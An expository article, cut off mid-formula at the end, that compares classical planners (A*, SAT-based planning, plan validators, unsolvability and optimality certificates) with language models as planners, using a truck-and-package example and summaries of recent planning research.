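# Language models as planners: what their plans guarantee, compared with search over an explicit world model

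## What a plan, a world model and a guarantee are

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. For most of the field's history, classical planners did this work. A classical planner takes a written description of a small world, in which every action has exactly one outcome and the starting situation is fully known, and searches that description for a sequence that reaches the goal. More recently, people have begun to ask language models for plans. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It can answer a planning request in ordinary English without a written description of the world.

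Suppose a haulier gives the same delivery problem to a planner and a language model, and both return the same five actions. The plans are equally good, because whether a plan works depends only on the plan and the world. But the haulier has different grounds for trusting them. There is a proof that any plan the planner returns will work, provided its written description of the world is accurate. For the language model, the haulier has only a record, perhaps a very good one, of how often its earlier plans worked. Comparing these two kinds of evidence requires a few definitions.

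### States, actions and the rule that connects them

Much of the vocabulary goes back to *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971), which describes a problem solver from the Stanford Research Institute. It used "world model" for a description of one situation, and the program searched for actions that would turn the initial world model into one satisfying the goal. An explicit world model now means a full written description of the possible situations, the actions, what each action requires and what it changes. An implicit world model is whatever representation of an environment a neural network has learned in its weights and activations, which nobody can read directly.

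A *state* is a set of facts, the ones true at a given moment. Planners usually add a convention, the closed-world assumption, under which any fact missing from the list is false. An *action* has *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before anyone can take it, and *effects*, which come as a list of facts the action deletes and a list of facts it adds. If the preconditions of action *a* hold in state *s*, the next state *s′* is

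*s′* = (*s* − facts that *a* deletes) + facts that *a* adds

and every other fact stays as it was. If the preconditions do not hold, there is no next state. Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, leave *s′* undefined in that case, and with it everything that would have followed. A *goal* is a set of facts that must hold at the end.

The standard format for describing planning problems is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for the first International Planning Competition. A domain file lists the kinds of object, the kinds of fact and the actions, and a task file lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. The same domain file for deliveries can therefore serve any number of delivery tasks.

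### A truck, a package and three cities

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) explains planning with a truck that takes a package from Paris to London. Adding a third city, Lille, makes the example just long enough for a plan to contain a mistake. The only routes are between Paris and Lille and between Lille and London. The truck starts in Lille, the package starts in Paris, and the goal is to have the package in London.

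There are three kinds of action. Driving requires the truck to be in the city it leaves and a route to the next one; it deletes the truck's old position and adds the new one. Loading looks like this in PDDL:

```
(:action load
  :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?c - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?p ?c) (at ?t ?c))
  :effect (and (in ?p ?t) (not (at ?p ?c))))
```

Loading a package into a truck requires both to be in the same city. Afterwards, the package is in the truck and no longer in the city. Unloading requires the package to be in the truck, and moves it from the truck to the city where the truck is.

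The truck can be in three places and the package in four (three cities, or the truck), so this world has 3 × 4 = 12 states. Its shortest plan has five actions:

| Action | Truck afterwards | Package afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | Lille | Paris |
| drive to Paris | Paris | Paris |
| load the package | Paris | in the truck |
| drive to Lille | Lille | in the truck |
| drive to London | London | in the truck |
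| unload the package | London | London |

A shorter proposed plan is to load the package in Lille, drive to London and unload the package. This plan fails at its first action, because the preconditions for loading in Lille are that the truck and the package are both there, and only the truck is. The plan still reads well because London is the next city along and the actions come in the expected order.

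A program that applies each action's effects without checking its preconditions, and then checks only the final state against the goal, would miss the error. Loading in Lille deletes "package in Lille", which was never true, and adds "package in the truck". The drive and the unloading then go through normally, and the final state contains "package in London", as the goal requires. But it also still contains "package in Paris", because no action deleted it, so the program has met the goal only by duplicating the package.

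A plan is *valid* if each action's preconditions hold in the state where the plan takes it and the final state satisfies the goal. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) scores language models with a program that first checks that it can read each line as an action, then applies these two tests. One bad step in a plan of two hundred makes the whole plan invalid.

Errors at the first step are common. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025), in a version updated with 2026 models, reports that 58.3% of the invalid plans collected broke a precondition with their first action. People make this mistake too. In the informal version of the delivery story that Corrêa and colleagues give, the truck starts in Paris already carrying the package, and the plan begins by loading it. Most readers will not notice that this plan is also invalid under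 the loading action above.

### Soundness, completeness and optimality

Validity is a property of one plan. The next three properties belong to the system that produces plans.

A planner is *sound* if every plan it returns is valid. Similarly, a sound checker accepts only valid plans. A planner's soundness is a theorem about its algorithm, and for simple algorithms the proof is short. The textbook chapter *State-Space Planning* proves it for a program that begins at the starting state and repeatedly chooses an action whose preconditions hold. The program's current state is always the state that the actions chosen so far would produce, and the program returns its list of actions only when that state satisfies the goal. The list is therefore a valid plan, and nobody needs to inspect it to know this.

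A planner can be sound without being good at planning. Silver's Princeton lecture slides, *Planning in Factored Spaces* (2025), start with the "stupidest possible algorithm", which picks applicable actions at random until the goal holds. This algorithm is sound because it takes only actions whose preconditions hold and stops only when it reaches the goal. On the truck task, it needs 47 actions on average, although five are enough. A strong language model will plan far better than this, but it is not sound.

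A planner is *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. Lecture slides from Oregon State University also require a complete planner to answer "no solution" when there is none, and a University of Basel course describes the planner's job as returning either a plan or a proof that no plan exists. This stronger requirement matters when a user would act on a "no". If the route between Paris and Lille is removed, the truck can only shuttle between Lille and London while the package sits in Paris. An exhaustive search checks the two reachable states, finds the goal in neither, and so proves the delivery impossible. If a language model replies that the delivery is impossible, it may well be right, but its reply is not a proof.

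The qualification about time and memory matters because large tasks can have far more states than any computer could visit. A complete planner may therefore run for as long as anyone is willing to wait without returning an answer.

A planner is *optimal* if the plan it returns has the lowest possible cost, which in the truck example means the fewest actions. Much planning research doesn't require optimality. The TDDD48 online textbook's *Overview of Classical Planning Algorithms* explains that *satisficing* planning accepts any valid plan, whereas an optimal planner must also rule out every plan with a lower cost. For the truck, we can do this by hand. The truck must drive to Paris before the package can be loaded there, which takes two actions. The truck then needs at least two drives to reach London, and unloading the package takes one more action, so no plan can have fewer than five actions.

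The haulier can find out whether the language model's plan is valid by checking the preconditions of its five actions one at a time. After that check, the haulier knows as much about the validity of this plan as about that of the planner's. The check does not show that five actions is the minimum. To establish that, the haulier needs either a separate argument, like the one just given, or a planner whose algorithm guarantees a shortest plan.

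### Proof and measured success

Suppose someone proposes a general recipe for deliveries: drive to the package, load it, drive to the destination, and unload it. To gain confidence in the recipe, we could try it on many maps and count how often it works, or we could prove that it always works.

The proof assumes that the package starts in a city, since a package already in the truck cannot be loaded, and that the truck can get from any city to any other. Under these assumptions, the recipe works on every map, however many cities it has. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between proof and testing for its own planner. A proof covers every task that meets its assumptions, however large, which testing on examples cannot do.

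Counting successes gives a number that is weaker in two ways. First, a perfect score doesn't rule out a small failure rate. If the recipe failed on one map in a hundred, it would still have about a 37% chance of succeeding on 100 maps in a row, and about a 5% chance on 300. Second, the number applies only to maps like those in the sample. If the tester's program never starts with the package in the truck, no amount of testing will expose a flaw that appears only in that case. Testing therefore also depends on assumptions, but they are left implicit in the choice of examples. Stein and colleagues make this complaint about planning research in general, where the intended range of tasks is usually defined only by a fixed test set or the code that generates one.

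A high success rate is still useful evidence, and it can point to the right conclusion well before anyone has a proof. Stein and colleagues recall that language models had already written Python programs that solved every test task in 14 benchmark domains. When researchers checked those programs by hand, they found that the programs did solve every task in those domains, which the test scores alone could not establish.

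A proof covers only the written model. In the example, the truck uses no fuel and the crossing to London never closes, so a plan can be provably valid in the model and still leave a real driver stranded at Calais. A bug in the program that implements an algorithm can also break a guarantee proved for the algorithm.

### The dispute over language models

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token by a statistical calculation over the text so far. Armony and colleagues infer from this that language models do not evaluate the preconditions and effects of actions, which is the central operation of a classical planner. That claim is probably too strong for recent models, which often write out a long reasoning trace before they answer and can go through preconditions there in words, although nothing forces what they write to be correct.

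Whether such a system can plan has been disputed for several years. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argued that language models cannot plan by themselves but can usefully propose candidates for other programs to check. In their earlier tests, only about 12% of the plans from GPT-4, the best model, were valid. They also argued that others came to believe the opposite because they mistook knowledge about planning for the ability to plan. Planning requires knowing what actions exist and what they do, and also assembling that knowledge into a sequence whose steps do not undo one another. Language models have much of this knowledge, and it can seem sufficient for a "wedding plan" that nobody will execute line by line. The result looks reasonable to a lay reader, but it can contain errors, such as loading the package in Lille, that appear only when someone tries to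 carry it out.

They also argued that a model that spends the same time on every token, whatever the question, cannot be reasoning its way to the answer. Kambhampati made a similar point in a tutorial at ICML, a machine-learning conference, saying that language models guess at undecidable questions as fast as at trivial ones, with no guarantee that either guess is right. This argument has held up less well than their other one, because a model that writes a longer trace for a harder problem does spend more computation on it.

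The evidence on ability has changed considerably since then. Corrêa and colleagues gave 360 new tasks to several language models and to leading classical planners. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, while Scorpion Maidu, the strongest classical planner in the comparison, solved 234. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models cannot plan at all. Yet Corrêa and colleagues also state that planning with a language model is neither sound nor complete, and they ran every plan through a separate validation program and discarded those that failed. In a post for Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati had asked "who is certifying the correctness of the final answer", and the two camps essentially agree that it has to be something other than the language model.

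The difference is clearest in the tasks that each system failed to solve, 126 for Scorpion Maidu and 115 for Gemini. When a sound planner runs out of time or memory, it returns no plan, so the user knows it failed. A language model that fails may still return a complete list of actions that looks no different from Gemini's 245 working plans.

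## How a classical planner searches its model

The truck example has only 12 states, so a classical planner could list them all, note which actions connect them, and read off the shortest route to the goal. Most tasks have far too many states for this, so a planner generates them as it needs them, beginning at the starting state, and tries to reach the goal before it runs out of time or memory. When the plan has to be optimal, the usual method is A* (pronounced "A star"), which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968.

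### A* on the truck example

A* keeps an *open list* of states that it has reached but not yet explored. For each state *s* it stores *g*(*s*), the cost of the cheapest route it has found from the start, and a link to the previous state and action on that route. A heuristic supplies *h*(*s*), an estimate of the cost still to come. The sum *f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*) estimates the cost of a whole plan that passes through *s*. A* repeats four steps:

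1. Take the state with the lowest *f* off the open list. If the list is empty, report that there is no plan.
2. If this state satisfies the goal, follow the links back to the start and return the actions in forward order.
3. Otherwise *expand* the state: find every action whose preconditions hold in it, and compute the next state for each one.
4. Put each next state on the open list with its *g*, *h* and link, unless A* already has a route to that state which costs no more.

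In the truck example every action costs 1. A suitable heuristic counts the drives, loadings and unloadings that remain. At the start, the truck needs one drive to reach Paris, one loading, two drives to London and one unloading, so *h* = 5. The search then runs as follows:

| State taken off the list | *g* | *h* | *f* | New states on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| truck in Lille, package in Paris | 0 | 5 | 5 | truck in Paris (*f* = 5), truck in London (*f* = 7) |
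| truck in Paris, package in Paris | 1 | 4 | 5 | package in the truck (*f* = 5) |
| truck in Paris, package in the truck | 2 | 3 | 5 | truck in Lille (*f* = 5) |
| truck in Lille, package in the truck | 3 | 2 | 5 | truck in London (*f* = 5), package in Lille (*f* = 7) |
| truck in London, package in the truck | 4 | 1 | 5 | package in London (*f* = 5) |
| truck in London, package in London | 5 | 0 | 5 | none: this is the goal |

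A* expands five states. The two wrong moves, driving to London without the package and unloading it in Lille, stay on the list at *f* = 7. If *h* were 0 everywhere, A* would explore states in order of their cost from the start and expand between seven and nine of them, depending on how it broke ties. The difference is small here but can be very large on bigger tasks.

We could write this heuristic because we know about trucks. A general planner has to derive one from the PDDL description, and a common method is to ignore the facts that actions delete. A truck that drives from Lille to Paris is then in both cities. It can load the package in Paris, drive straight from Lille to London, and unload, which takes four actions. The length of the shortest plan in this relaxed problem is a heuristic called *h*⁺. It never overestimates, because every real plan also works when deletions are ignored.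 Computing *h*⁺ exactly is slow, so some planners use a rougher estimate, *h*max, which considers only the required fact that takes the largest number of actions to reach. Unloading in London requires the package to be in the truck (two actions away) and the truck to be in London (one action away), so *h*max is 2 plus 1 for the unloading, or 3.

### Why the plan is valid

A* is sound for the same reason as the simpler planners described earlier. It simulates each action under the model's rules, so the plan it traces back from the goal contains only steps that the model allows.

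In *A∗ with hmax Definitely Finds Optimal Plans*, Behnke, Kilian and Gattinger (2026) turn this idea into a proof that a computer can check. They use *invariants*, conditions that hold when the search begins and that every expansion preserves. One invariant is that an allowed action connects each reached state to the state its link points to. Another is that the linked state is strictly closer to the start, so the links cannot run in a circle and must end at the start. The returned list of actions is then a valid plan, since the state it leads to has also passed the goal test.

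Another invariant makes A* complete: every reached state is either still on the open list or has had all its neighbours reached. If the list empties before A* finds a goal, A* has visited every state reachable from the start, so no plan exists. This argument requires a finite number of states, which classical planning always has. Behnke and colleagues mention a 2025 result that A* can miss an existing path in an infinite graph, even with a perfect heuristic.

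The argument for validity does not involve *h*, so a bad heuristic can slow the search down or lead to a suboptimal plan, but it cannot make A* return an invalid one. A bad heuristic can also make a planner miss a plan. Planners usually discard a state when *h* is infinite, which marks the state as a dead end. If that is wrong, they may discard the only route to the goal.

### Why the plan is optimal

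A* returns an optimal plan if its heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining cost. Admissibility is hard to check directly because it concerns every plan from every state. It is easier to check two conditions that each concern only one state or one action:

- *h*(*s*) = 0 in every goal state;
- *h*(*s*) ≤ *c*(*a*) + *h*(*s′*) whenever action *a*, with cost *c*(*a*), leads from *s* to *s′*.

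The second condition, *consistency*, is that no action lowers the estimate by more than the action's cost. The truck heuristic meets this condition because driving brings the truck at most one city nearer to where it has to go, and loading or unloading removes at most one item from the count.

To see why the two conditions imply admissibility, take any plan from *s*, with actions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ leading through states *s*₁ to *s*ₙ. Applying consistency to one action after another gives

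*h*(*s*) ≤ *c*(*a*₁) + *h*(*s*₁) ≤ *c*(*a*₁) + *c*(*a*₂) + *h*(*s*₂) ≤ … ≤ *c*(*a*₁) + … + *c*(*a*ₙ) + *h*(*s*ₙ).

The last state is a goal, so *h*(*s*ₙ) = 0 and the right side reduces to the cost of the plan. So *h*(*s*) is at most the cost of any plan from *s*, including the cheapest. If there is no plan from *s*, the true cost is infinite and *h*(*s*) cannot exceed it. Pereira and colleagues use this argument in LeanPlan, where a proof checker confirms the two conditions for each heuristic.

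Any plan that A* returns with an admissible heuristic is optimal. Suppose instead that it returned a plan of cost *C* although an optimal plan had a lower cost, *C\**. Let *n* be the first state on the optimal plan that A* had not yet expanded with the lowest possible *g*. Such a state exists because the plan ends in a goal, and A* stops at goals instead of expanding them. Either *n* is the start or A* had already expanded the state before it with the lowest possible *g*, so *n* was on the open list with the correct *g*. Since *h* does not overestimate, *f*(*n*) was at most *C\**. The goal state that A* removed from the list had *h* = 0 and therefore *f* = *C*, which is greater than *C\**. A* always removes a state with the lowest *f*, so it would have removed *n* first, which contradicts the assumption.

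This also explains why A* tests for the goal when it takes a state off the list. When A* first adds a goal state to the list, it may not yet have found the best route to that state.

The argument fails if the heuristic overestimates the remaining cost. Suppose the example also has a direct road from Paris to London that costs 4, and the heuristic gives 10 instead of 2 for the loaded truck in Lille. That state then has *f* = 13, while the loaded truck in London, reached by the direct road, has *f* = 6 + 1 = 7. A* takes the direct road and returns a valid plan of cost 7, although the route through Lille costs 5.

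When Behnke and colleagues wrote out the 1968 proof for a proof checker, they found that Hart, Nilsson and Raphael had assumed, without proving it, that the optimal plan always has a state left to expand. The assumption was true and only needed a proof. A more serious problem arises when planners change their heuristic during the search. *A Formalism for Optimal Search with Dynamic Heuristics* (2025) points out that developers of such planners have claimed optimality from the classic results, which assume that each state's estimate stays fixed.

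### Planning as satisfiability, and Graphplan

A planner can also get its guarantees by turning the task into a logical formula. It first fixes a *horizon*, the maximum number of steps, and creates a true-or-false variable for every fact at every time and for every action at every step. Abdulaziz and Kurz (2020), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, build the formula from these requirements:

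- The facts at time 0 match the starting state, and the facts at the end satisfy the goal.
- If an action happens at step *t*, its preconditions hold at time *t* and its effects hold at time *t* + 1.
- If a fact changes between *t* and *t* + 1, some action at step *t* has that change as an effect.

Without the last requirement, "package in London" could become true at the end without any action causing it. The planner passes the formula to a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that looks for values of the variables that make a formula true. For the truck, the solver finds no such values at horizons one to four but finds them at five, and the action variables that are true give the plan. The failures at shorter horizons prove that no shorter plan exists. Many planners let actions share a step if they do not interfere with each other, in which case the plan has the fewest steps but not necessarily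 the fewest actions.

To prove a task unsolvable by failing at longer and longer horizons, a planner needs an upper limit on how long the shortest plan could be. In the truck world, a shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it has at most 11 actions, and failure at horizon 11 would prove that the task is unsolvable.

Graphplan, which Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst developed in 1995, builds alternating layers of facts and actions. The first layer holds the facts that are true at the start. An action enters the next layer if its preconditions are present, and its effects enter the layer after that. Graphplan also records which pairs of facts or actions cannot occur together. This rules out a truck being in two cities at once, so "package in London" first appears after five layers of actions. Without these records, it would appear after three, the figure *h*max gives. Graphplan then works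 backwards from the goal to find a consistent set of actions, and adds another layer if it finds none.

### How hard planning is

A complete planner will find a plan if one exists, but it may take a very long time. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. This means that a program can always decide the question using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the task, and that the question is as hard as any other that can be decided within such a limit.

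Checking whether a plan exists takes little memory, even though a task with 100 facts can have 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 10³⁰, and a shortest plan may pass through a large share of them. To find out whether *N* actions can lead from state A to state B, Bylander's method tries every possible state M as a halfway point and checks whether *N*/2 actions lead from A to M and *N*/2 from M to B. It checks each half in the same way. The program has to remember only one halfway point for each level of splitting, so 100 facts require about 100 stored states, but trying all the halfway points would take impractically long.

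Bylander showed that the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE by translating a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into STRIPS actions so that a plan exists exactly when the machine accepts its input. A planner that was fast on every task could therefore quickly solve every problem that needs only polynomial memory, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

The result holds even if each action has at most two preconditions, both requiring a fact to be true, and at most two effects. The loading action in the truck example is this size. It matters more that actions can delete facts. If actions only add facts, each useful action makes a new fact true, so a shortest plan has no more actions than there are facts. If actions can also delete facts, progress on one part of the goal can undo another, and plans can become exponentially long. Moving *n* discs in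 the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Asking for a plan within a given length is, in general, just as hard as asking for any plan. The exact difficulty for actions with one precondition and one effect was still unknown in early 2026, according to *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS$_{1}^{1}$* (2026).

These findings, which Bylander called "not encouraging for domain-independent planning", concern the hardest tasks that can be written in the language. Many useful tasks are much easier. The general recipe for deliveries, for example, needs hardly any search. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) points out that successful planners exist for a wide range of domains. Optimal planning is still difficult in practice. In tests by Pereira and colleagues with a limit of five minutes per task, the leading optimal planner, Scorpion, solved 221 of 900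 competition tasks with its recommended heuristic and 157 with almost no guidance. Scorpion is complete, but it ran out of time or memory on the other tasks.

### Correct algorithms in faulty programs

The proofs so far concern algorithms, but users run programs, and programs have bugs. Behnke and colleagues write that "almost no planner is without an error in its implementation". The two ways to deal with such errors are to check each answer or to prove the program itself correct.

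Checking a plan is far easier than finding one. A *plan validator* reads the domain file, the task file and the plan, and simulates the plan to test whether it is valid. The most widely used validator is VAL, by Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox. A validator can be much simpler than a planner, so it is easier to inspect and should contain fewer mistakes.

Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found bugs in the plan validator VAL. It could not distinguish the facts (P OA OB) and (P O AOB), which look the same without the spaces. They could use this to construct invalid plans that VAL accepted. VAL also sometimes rejected valid plans, and it crashed on 111 competition tasks. Testing on the competition tasks had not exposed the confusion between facts, presumably because none of them used names that collide in this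 way.

Abdulaziz and Lammich built a replacement for VAL in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that uses a small central program to check every proof step. They proved that their validator accepts a plan if and only if the task is well formed and the plan is valid. A reader still has to agree with their definition of "valid", but it takes 50 lines, compared with 224 lines of code for the same job in VAL. The two validators are about equally fast. The proof does not cover the part of the validator that reads the files, and no validator can check whether the files describe the world correctly. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) does the same for plans whose actions take time.

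A validator checks plans, so it cannot detect the error when a planner wrongly reports that no plan exists. Abdulaziz and Kurz found such errors in Madagascar, a well-established planner that translates planning problems into satisfiability formulas. They compared it with their own translation method, which they had proved correct. In at least 24 cases, Madagascar produced a formula with no solution even though a plan existed within the horizon.

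Proving a whole planner correct avoids such errors but has often made the planner slow. Abdulaziz and Kurz's program is about ten times slower than Madagascar at producing formulas, and it frequently runs out of memory. The planner by Behnke and colleagues is the first to use a machine-checked A*. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and designed it to make the proofs easy. It goes through every combination of facts, including impossible ones. In the truck example, seven facts can change, so there are 128 combinations, of which only 12 are real states. A task with 14 facts took 24 minutes, and the practical limit is between 10 and 20 facts. Machine-checked planners don't have to be this slow. Without a heuristic, LeanPlan's machine-checked search solves almost as many tasks as Scorpion's.

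### Certificates that no plan, or no cheaper plan, exists

A planner can also justify a "no" by supplying a *certificate*, evidence that a separate program can check. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, use a set of states that meets three conditions:

- The starting state is in the set.
- No goal state is in the set.
- No action leads from a state in the set to a state outside it.

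A planning task is unsolvable if some set of states contains the start, contains no goal state, and has no action leading out of it, because every plan would begin in the set and stay there. Every unsolvable task has such a set, namely all the states reachable from the start.

In the truck example with the route between Paris and Lille removed, a suitable set consists of all states where the package is in Paris and the truck is not. This set contains the start but not the goal. The truck can drive between Lille and London without leaving the set, and nobody can load the package because the truck would have to be in Paris. Adding a thousand cities on the truck's side and fifty other packages would not make this description longer, but an exhaustive search would then have far too many states to visit.

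Eriksson and colleagues tested certificates of unsolvability on 702 unsolvable tasks. A* with *h*max proved 212 of them unsolvable. The version that also writes certificates proved 136, and the checker confirmed 123 of those within its limits. With a stronger heuristic, the figures were 223, 191 and 155. In both cases, the planner without certificates proved far more tasks unsolvable than the checker confirmed, although neither program was highly optimized. Better engineering can narrow this gap but probably not close it. Abdulaziz and Kurz note that short certificates cannot exist for all planning tasks unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal, and most researchers believe they are not.

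*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to proofs of optimality. Its certificates describe a set of pairs, each a state and the cost of reaching it. The set must include the start at cost 0, any action taken from a pair in the set must lead to a pair also in the set, and no goal state may appear with a cost below the claimed minimum.

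The truck heuristic provides such a set, consisting of all pairs in which the cost so far plus *h*(*s*) is at least 5. At the start, the cost is 0 and *h* is 5, so the sum is 5. An action adds 1 to the cost and lowers *h* by at most 1, so the sum never falls. At the goal *h* is 0, so the cost must be at least 5. Dold and colleagues show how to make A* write certificates as it searches, including a proof that its heuristic does not overestimate.

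Researchers have begun to verify the checkers, which are also programs, and the methods behind them. *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning* (Traytel, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that a valid certificate of the kind used by Dold and colleagues establishes the minimum cost. *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning* presents a checker, verified in Lean, for tasks with no solution. With a verified checker, a user can rely on a planner's claim that a task has no solution without trusting any of the planner's code.

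## How a language model writes a plan

A classical planner cannot return a plan that loads the package in Lille, because it considers only actions whose preconditions hold. A language model writes a plan by the same procedure it uses for any other text, and that procedure has no such restriction:

1. The network reads the text so far (the request plus whatever the model has already written) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score.
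2. A formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
3. The software picks one token, usually at random according to these probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text.
4. The process repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end.

Suppose a model answers the truck problem directly and begins with "Load the package in". No city can complete this line correctly, because the truck and the package start in different cities. The word "Load" was already a mistake, but the procedure has no step that deletes a word, so the model will go on to name a city and probably write several more fluent lines.

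Training makes such mistakes rarer. In most texts about deliveries, people drive to a package before they load it, so "Drive" should get a higher probability than "Load". But the formula never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so "Load" remains possible. Always picking the most probable token doesn't rule out mistakes either, since that token can be the wrong one. The network may also have learned to track the truck and the package in its activations, and there is some evidence that networks can do this, but the four steps would run the same way if it hadn't.

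### The constant-time argument

The network does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, however hard the question is. This is the basis of the argument that a language model cannot be reasoning its way to an answer. Kambhampati and colleagues gave the example of deciding whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms in first-order logic. If it does not, a search for a proof may never end, yet a language model that has to reply "yes" or "no" will do so at once.

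In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) calls the way a language model writes a plan "approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a language model builds a likely continuation word by word, mixing pieces of many texts. This would explain both why it can produce plans that nobody has written before and why those plans contain errors.

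The main evidence came from changing the names in planning tasks. On a standard benchmark about stacking blocks, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 tasks without seeing an example. When Kambhampati's group replaced the names of the actions and objects with misleading ones and left the logic alone, GPT-4 solved one. The change doesn't affect classical planners, because their search doesn't depend on the names.

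Kambhampati accepts that spotting patterns is useful, but counts it as reasoning only if the solver can also establish from first principles that its guess is right. By that standard, even a model with a perfect score might only be retrieving answers, so test results alone cannot show whether it reasons.

The reply to the constant-time argument is that a model can do more computation by writing more tokens. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this reply in a footnote, arguing that step-by-step prompts or training change the nature of the original prompt or training. That is a fair point about a single pass of the network, but someone who wants a plan cares about what the whole system can do.

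### What a reasoning trace adds

The extra computation makes a large difference. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number, and asked them to add up the numbers for several of the words. The prompt contained the list and the instructions, so the models needed no outside knowledge and had nothing to plan. DeepSeek-V3 could handle at most about six words when it had to answer directly, while DeepSeek-R1, the version that writes a reasoning trace, could handle over 100.

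A trace also lets a model revise its plan before it gives an answer. In one case from *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark of planning tasks with added constraints, R1 first planned to go back for an object and then switched to carrying it along. *LexiCon* also found that reasoning models wrote longer traces for tasks with longer optimal plans.

Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning. As Kambhampati and colleagues describe it in a 2026 position paper, the model writes a trace and an answer to a practice problem, and a separate program checks the answer. The training software then changes the network's weights so that sequences ending in correct answers become more probable and those ending in wrong answers less so. The paper describes the result as "compiling the signal from the verifier into the model parameters". For planning, a validator such as VAL could check the answers.

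This training probably explains much of the improvement since GPT-4. A model that has lost reward thousands of times for breaking preconditions will break them less often. But the program checked only the answers to practice problems. On a new problem, the model still picks tokens in the same way, and although its probabilities are better, the program doesn't check the plan. The reward also depends only on the answer, so this training doesn't require the trace to be correct.

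### Mazes with checkable traces

The traces of large models run for pages in ordinary language, which makes them nearly impossible to check mechanically. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, therefore trained small models on traces that a program could check. They took a network design with 0.5 billion parameters, reduced it to about 380 million by cutting its vocabulary to 944 tokens, and trained it from scratch to find paths through mazes of 30 by 30 cells.

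Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a trace of A* solving it, and the resulting path. The trace had an entry for each time A* added a cell to the open list or removed one, with the cell's *g* and *h* values. A program checked each trace a model wrote by replaying its entries, and rejected the trace at the first illegal one, such as exploring a wall or removing a cell that was never on the open list. It also rejected traces that led to a different path from the one in the model's answer.

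Some models learned from branching mazes, which have no loops, and others from cave-like mazes with randomly placed walls. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on *swapped* traces, which paired each maze and its correct path with the A* record of a different maze. Finally, they trained the models with a round of reinforcement learning. The table shows results on new mazes of the type each model had trained on.

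| Training data | Correct plans | Valid traces among these | Correct plans after reinforcement learning | Valid traces among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching mazes, no traces | 10.0% | – | – | – |
| Branching mazes, correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| Branching mazes, swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Cave-like mazes, correct traces | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
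| Cave-like mazes, swapped traces | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

Even the models trained only on correct traces sometimes produced a correct plan after an invalid trace. In the cave-like mazes, 19% of the correct plans followed an invalid trace, and after reinforcement learning 57% did. This also became more common when the search was longer than any in training. In a separate test on the hardest branching mazes, only 16.2% of the plans were correct, and nearly half of those followed an invalid trace. A program running A* would take longer on such mazes but would still solve them.

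The most surprising result is that the swapped traces raised the share of correct plans in branching mazes from 10% to 83%, even though they contained no information about the maze being solved. The extra tokens clearly helped, but not by describing a search. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a trace may work as an addition to the prompt that makes the right answer more likely, even if people can't make sense of it.

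They also doubt that a longer trace reflects more computation spent on a harder problem. For the model trained on branching mazes, trace length closely followed the length of the A* search in mazes of that kind (a rank correlation of 0.98), but the correlation was only 0.02 in cave-like mazes. In grids without walls, where the task is trivial, the model solved 5 of 100 and often kept writing until it reached its length limit. LexiCon's finding doesn't necessarily conflict with this, since it compared trace length with the length of the plan, not the difficulty of finding it. Large models have also trained on a much wider range of problems, so fewer tasks are unfamiliar to them.

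The results from these small models show that a model can benefit from a trace that does not describe how it arrived at its plan. A sensible-looking trace is therefore poor evidence that a plan is valid, whatever the model's size. But the experiment cannot show that the content of a frontier model's trace is irrelevant, because the small models were trained only on mazes and a follow-up test with a larger model gave rather different results.

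In that test, Valmeekam and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, a model already trained on ordinary text. Accuracy was higher with correct traces than with swapped ones on all five types of maze, in one case 99.3% compared with 76.6%. On four of the five types, accuracy was slightly or much lower with swapped traces than with no traces. Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with the earlier ones, because the model could still reach high accuracy with invalid traces. But the new results seem to point the other way on whether the content of the trace matters. The test is not decisive either, because Qwen3-8B may already have been trained on mazes.

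### How errors accumulate

Every action in a plan is a chance to make a mistake. If each step is right with probability *p*, and whether one step is right has no effect on the others, the probability that all *n* steps are right is

*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *pⁿ*

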